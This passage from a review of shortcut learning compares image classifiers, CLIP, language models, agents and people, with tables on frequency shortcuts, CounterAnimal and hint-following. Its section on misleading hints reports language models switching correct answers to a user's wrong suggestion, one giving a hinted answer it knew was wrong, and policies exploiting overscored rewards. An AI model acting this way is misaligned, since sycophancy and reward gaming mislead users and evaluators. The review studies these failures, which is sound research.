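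Choosing models by internal score can also hide evidence that the score is misleading. Teney and colleagues criticise studies that discard every model below the best internal accuracy and then report no relation between internal and external results. They recommend tracking accuracy on several sources throughout training. For Camelyon17, this would mean keeping early versions of a model and testing them on data from a hospital not used in training, much as developers test early versions of a policy to find where its true reward peaks.

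### Other explanations for a drop

A model's score can drop between hospitals for many reasons besides a shortcut. In the data of Zech and colleagues, most Mount Sinai scans came from portable machines used for inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels also differed, because the program that read Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, and the other two sources used stricter rules. A model could score lower at a second hospital because the cases are harder or the labels are less accurate. It could also score higher for the opposite reasons, which would hide the effect of a shortcut.

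Evaluators can rule out some of these explanations by changing one thing at a time, as with the engineered pneumonia rates, the stricter COVID-19 labels and the swapped markers. For each check, someone must have thought of the cause and have data on it. Brown and colleagues could test for age and race only because the datasets recorded them.

Published cases do not show how common shortcut failures are in use, because researchers investigate the systems and cues they already suspect, and hospitals may not record the outcomes that would reveal an error. If doctors order further tests only for patients whom a model flags, many of the diagnoses it misses will never appear in the data.

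## Which findings carry over between kinds of system

Evaluators of a new kind of system usually have little direct evidence about its shortcuts, so they rely on what researchers learned from older kinds. Much of that knowledge comes from image classifiers, and four findings recur:

- Networks learn simpler cues first.
- Crossed tests show whether a model relies on a cue.
- More varied training widens a model's validity range.
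- Larger models still take shortcuts.

These findings may not hold for vision-language models such as CLIP, for language models, for agents such as robots and game players, or for people and animals.

### Which cue a network learns first

An image can be split into waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies carry fine detail, such as fur. Networks that predict numerical values tend to learn low frequencies first. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues examined whether classifiers do the same in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023). They generated four sets of small images, each with four classes. In each set, one class used a single band of frequencies, from the lowest band in the first set to the highest in the last. The networks learned that class first in all four sets.

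A classifier first learns the cue that best separates the classes, and that cue may be fine detail. In photographs, the networks quickly learned zebras, whose images have unusually strong middle and high frequencies. An evaluator can't list the "simple" cues without looking at the training data.

There is little comparable evidence for other systems. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes a language model trained on synthetic arithmetic problems, in some of which one number's value correlated directly with the answer. Throughout training, the model skipped intermediate steps more often on those problems. It evidently used the shortcut, but the experiment doesn't show whether it learned the shortcut before the full procedure.

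### Frequency shortcuts in other networks and datasets

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues measured how much a trained network relies on each frequency by removing it from the images of a class and recording how much the loss rose. They then removed all but the most important 5% of frequencies from every test image. If the network still recognises the class, but also gives its label to many other images, the remaining frequencies act as a shortcut. The networks below learned ten classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

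| Network | Class | Images of the class recognised | Other images given that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Zebra | 80% | 12% |
| ResNet18 | Container ship | 54% | 19% |
| ResNet50 (larger) | Zebra | 16% | 5% |
| ResNet50 (larger) | Container ship | 70% | 23% |
| ResNet50 (larger) | Airliner | 54% | 22% |
| ResNet18 trained on restyled images | Siamese cat | 98% | 55% |

The larger network relied less on the zebra shortcut but had one for airliners that the smaller network lacked. Two standard methods of altering the training images both weakened the zebra shortcut, but one weakened the ship shortcut and the other strengthened it. Restyling the images to disguise texture removed both shortcuts but produced the strong one for cats.

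The researchers then tested ViT-B, a large network of a different design, on the frequencies they had found for the network trained on restyled images. ViT-B recognised 82% of Siamese cats and 92% of container ships, and they conclude that it can exploit the other network's shortcuts. The result for cats supports this, but the result for ships doesn't, because the other network itself recognised only 6% of ships from the same frequencies.

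The cat shortcut also carried over to a second dataset of drawings, sculptures and toys, which had tabby cats in place of Siamese ones. When only the selected frequencies were left in the images, the network trained on restyled images labelled 93% of the cats and 74% of everything else as cats. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues warn that a new test set containing the same cue can make a network appear to generalise. They describe accuracy on the unfiltered tabby cats as above average, but in their figures it is below average for five of the six networks.

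### Photographs chosen to mislead CLIP

The photographs of polar bears on grass that CLIP models often misclassify come from the CounterAnimal dataset. To build it, Wang, Lin and colleagues (*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, 2024) labelled the backgrounds of wildlife photographs, then used one CLIP model to find an easy and a hard background for each animal. They kept only the animals for which the model's accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between the two backgrounds. The model correctly classified 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass.

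Despite their reputation for robustness, CLIP models lost more accuracy on the hard photographs than networks trained on ImageNet did. The comparison was unequal because a CLIP model had selected the photographs, so the researchers built a second collection selected by a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table gives the drop in accuracy from easy to hard photographs in percentage points.

| Design | Training | Photographs selected with CLIP | Photographs selected with an ImageNet network |
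|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 23.3 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |

Photographs selected because they mislead either ImageNet classifiers or CLIP also mislead the other, but in every pair the kind of model used for selection did worse, so such a test can't show which kind is more robust. ImageNet networks also have an advantage because they trained on the classes these tests use. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) suggests this is probably why they beat CLIP on most robustness benchmarks.

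Wang, Lin and colleagues also compared the two training methods under equal conditions, training models on the same coloured digits either with CLIP's method of matching images to text or with ordinary labels. The table gives accuracy with two classes when the test data reversed the relationship between colour and label.

| Digit matches label in training | Colour matches label in training | CLIP's method | Ordinary labels |
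|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 81.9% | 80.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| 75% | 90% | 16.4% | 17.1% |

The two methods give almost the same results, and both do badly when colour is the more reliable signal, as Li's two-signal model predicts. The differences between CLIP and ImageNet models on photographs therefore probably come from their training data.

### How much of the drop comes from the background

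The easy and hard photographs may also differ in pose, distance and viewpoint. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) masked groups of image regions in turn to see which supported CLIP's label. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the background was the main source of only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors. Background errors would then account for about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. Most errors confused similar animals, such as a jaguar with a cheetah.

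This estimate may be too low. When an animal already looks like a cheetah, open grassland could be enough to make "cheetah" the prediction, and the method would attribute that error to the animal. Agarwal and colleagues also used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 classes into 20 kinds of background. Accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points, with drops of over 50 points for some classes and almost none for others. Some of the drop may have occurred because the editing damaged the objects.

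*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also questions the background explanation. A method that separates the object from its background left two CLIP models' gaps on CounterAnimal almost unchanged, at about 10% and 6%.

A crossed test, which shows the same objects against different backgrounds, gives clearer evidence that CLIP also relies on the background. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water.

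### Larger models and more varied data

Larger CLIP models did better on CounterAnimal. Among those trained on the same two billion image-text pairs, the smallest misclassified 27.1% of easy photographs and 51.3% of hard ones, while the largest misclassified 12.4% and 23.0%. The gap shrank from 24.2 points to 10.6, but each model's error rate was still about 1.9 times as high on the hard photographs as on the easy ones. Wang, Lin and colleagues found that larger models were still more robust on a measure that allows for overall accuracy, but every CLIP model they tested had a gap of at least 6.6 points.

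More training data helped less. For one design, increasing the data from 400 million to two billion pairs reduced the drop only from 20.9 to 20.0 points. A model of the same design trained on two billion carefully filtered pairs had a drop of 14.4 points.

The original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), reports that CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted data by up to 75%. This advantage may depend on how developers use the model. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) found that, after further training on wildlife photographs, CLIP models followed the same trend as models pretrained on ImageNet.

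Broader training can introduce other weaknesses. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious visual cues than linear classifiers, but much worse with text inside images and with ambiguous names such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine.

The kind of variety matters in other systems too. More camera viewpoints helped robots only when different tasks shared them. Corrections about capital cities did not stop a language model from agreeing with wrong answers about divisors.

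### Misleading hints in language models

For a language model, the cue can be a hint in the prompt. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six older models questions about mathematics and general knowledge, then repeated the questions with a wrong answer suggested by the user or attributed to a Stanford professor. The table shows the share of originally correct answers that changed to the suggested one.

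| Model | User, direct answer | User, with reasoning | Professor, direct answer | Professor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |

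Writing out the reasoning first helped five of the six models but made Claude 3.5 Sonnet worse. Other studies also give mixed results. *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained to reason were generally more easily swayed by superficial cues that imitate reflection than ordinary models of similar size were.

Hints have more effect when a model is unsure. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), reasoning made all three models more likely to turn an uncertain answer into the user's wrong one, at rates of up to 56.1%. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) offers a simple model that fits much of the effect of hints. In its most basic form, a hint multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by a constant k, so a probability p becomes

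kp / (1 − p + kp).

If a hint multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by 10, that answer's probability rises from 2% to 17%, or from 40% to 87%. The same hint therefore rarely changes a confident answer but often changes an uncertain one. The study covered only three models, each with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and two of them still moved towards hints from sources that the prompt described as unreliable or malicious.

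Larger models still lose accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer, as every model configuration in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* did. Feng and colleagues also conclude that scale doesn't eliminate the tendency, but their models differ in developer and training as well as size.

*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) reports that stronger models followed wrong hints more often on hard mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 never followed wrong hints on these problems, but followed them 24% to 32% of the time on easier tasks. The paper attributes this to the ability a model needs to construct a plausible argument for the hint. Its examples fit this explanation poorly, because in eight failures the stronger model found the right answer, noted that the hint was wrong and gave the hinted answer anyway.

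In other cases, the hint does affect the reasoning. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and Siauw, 2026) studied models that reason about images while a user insists on a wrong answer. On tasks that required a lot of reasoning, restoring the model's own correct reasoning fixed 79.2% of the answers that had followed the user.

Crossed tests also work for hints that researchers plant in training. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026), a small language model earned more reward by learning to use a hint, then failed when the hint was missing or misleading.

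### People and animals

Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent skill disappeared once the researchers controlled for odour. The story is a good illustration but weak evidence, because it comes from a personal communication about work in the early 1990s.

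Their example from education is a student who learns a chapter about Hannibal by rote and correctly answers a question about how many elephants he had. Educational researchers call this surface learning, and it helps on typical multiple-choice exams. Such an exam resembles an in-distribution test, because it can't distinguish memorising the chapter from understanding it.

People also use context. According to Geirhos and colleagues, people react faster to objects in expected surroundings, but removing the context affects their answers much less than it affects a network's. The network told the stars from the moons by location. People typically use shape, though this is a general observation and not an experimental result.

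Two behavioural tests gave people and models the same crossed questions. People did far better than the models on CounterCount's altered pictures, but the best model did about as well as the human raters on CORE-100.

None of these comparisons shows that people and networks learn differently from the same evidence. Someone looking at stars and moons has spent years seeing that an object stays the same object when it moves, while the network has only the training pictures. A fair experiment would use unfamiliar shapes, give both learners the same examples and feedback, and test them on crossed cases. If people still chose shape, familiarity with those particular shapes could not explain it, though general experience with shapes could.

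### What prevents a finding from carrying over

A crossed test requires an agreed right answer. The second dataset in the frequency study replaced zebras with horses and counted "zebra" as the right label, and ResNet18 gave that label for only 3% of them. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues interpret this as a failure to learn the animal's shape, but most people would not call a horse a zebra either. Feng and colleagues had a similar problem with moral dilemmas and social attitudes. Models followed hints more often on these questions, but the questions have no correct answer, so we can't tell whether changing an answer was a mistake.

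Testing a model on cases where one cue disagrees with the property may also reveal little if the model combines many weak cues, as language models do in arithmetic. For example, a model that takes a majority vote of five independent cues, each right 80% of the time, is right 94% of the time. If a test makes one cue always wrong, accuracy drops only to 82%, so the model looks fairly robust. Accuracy drops to 51% with two cues always wrong and to zero with three.

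Unlike the grass in a photograph, a prompt can change what a language model is supposed to do. *SenseMath* (2026) measured how often models used quick calculation methods when a problem allowed them. The rate was at most 9% under strict instructions to calculate step by step, 20% to 39% with an ordinary request for reasoning, and 68% to 86% when the prompt encouraged number sense. These methods are valid, so using them is not an error, but an evaluator who tried only one prompt would have misjudged how readily the models use them. A professor's hint can be real evidence, so ignoring every hint isn't ideal.

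Some systems change their own inputs during training, so data that starts out varied may not stay varied. A policy moves towards answers that its reward model scores too highly, and an agent's actions determine what it sees next. For example, a CoinRun agent that has learned to run right gets little experience of turning back for a missed coin.

### The four findings by kind of system

"Untested" marks a lack of direct evidence, not evidence against the finding.

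| Finding | Image classifiers | Vision-language models | Language models | Agents | People and animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler cues come first | Supported if "simpler" means more distinctive: Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Crossed tests expose reliance | Supported: Hermann and colleagues | Supported: *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* | Supported: *When Confidence Rises Too Early* | Supported: *When Listening Becomes Easier* | Supported only by an anecdote in which researchers controlled for the cue: Geirhos and colleagues |
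| More varied training widens the validity range | Supported for some shortcuts, contradicted for others: Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues | Supported for broad training data: *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Contradicted for quantity alone: Wang, Lin and colleagues | Supported for corrections on the same subject: Azarbal and colleagues | Supported if tasks share the added conditions: Xing and colleagues | Untested |
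| Larger models still take shortcuts | Supported: Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues | Supported: Wang, Lin and colleagues | Supported, without a clean test of size: Feng and colleagues | Untested | Untested |
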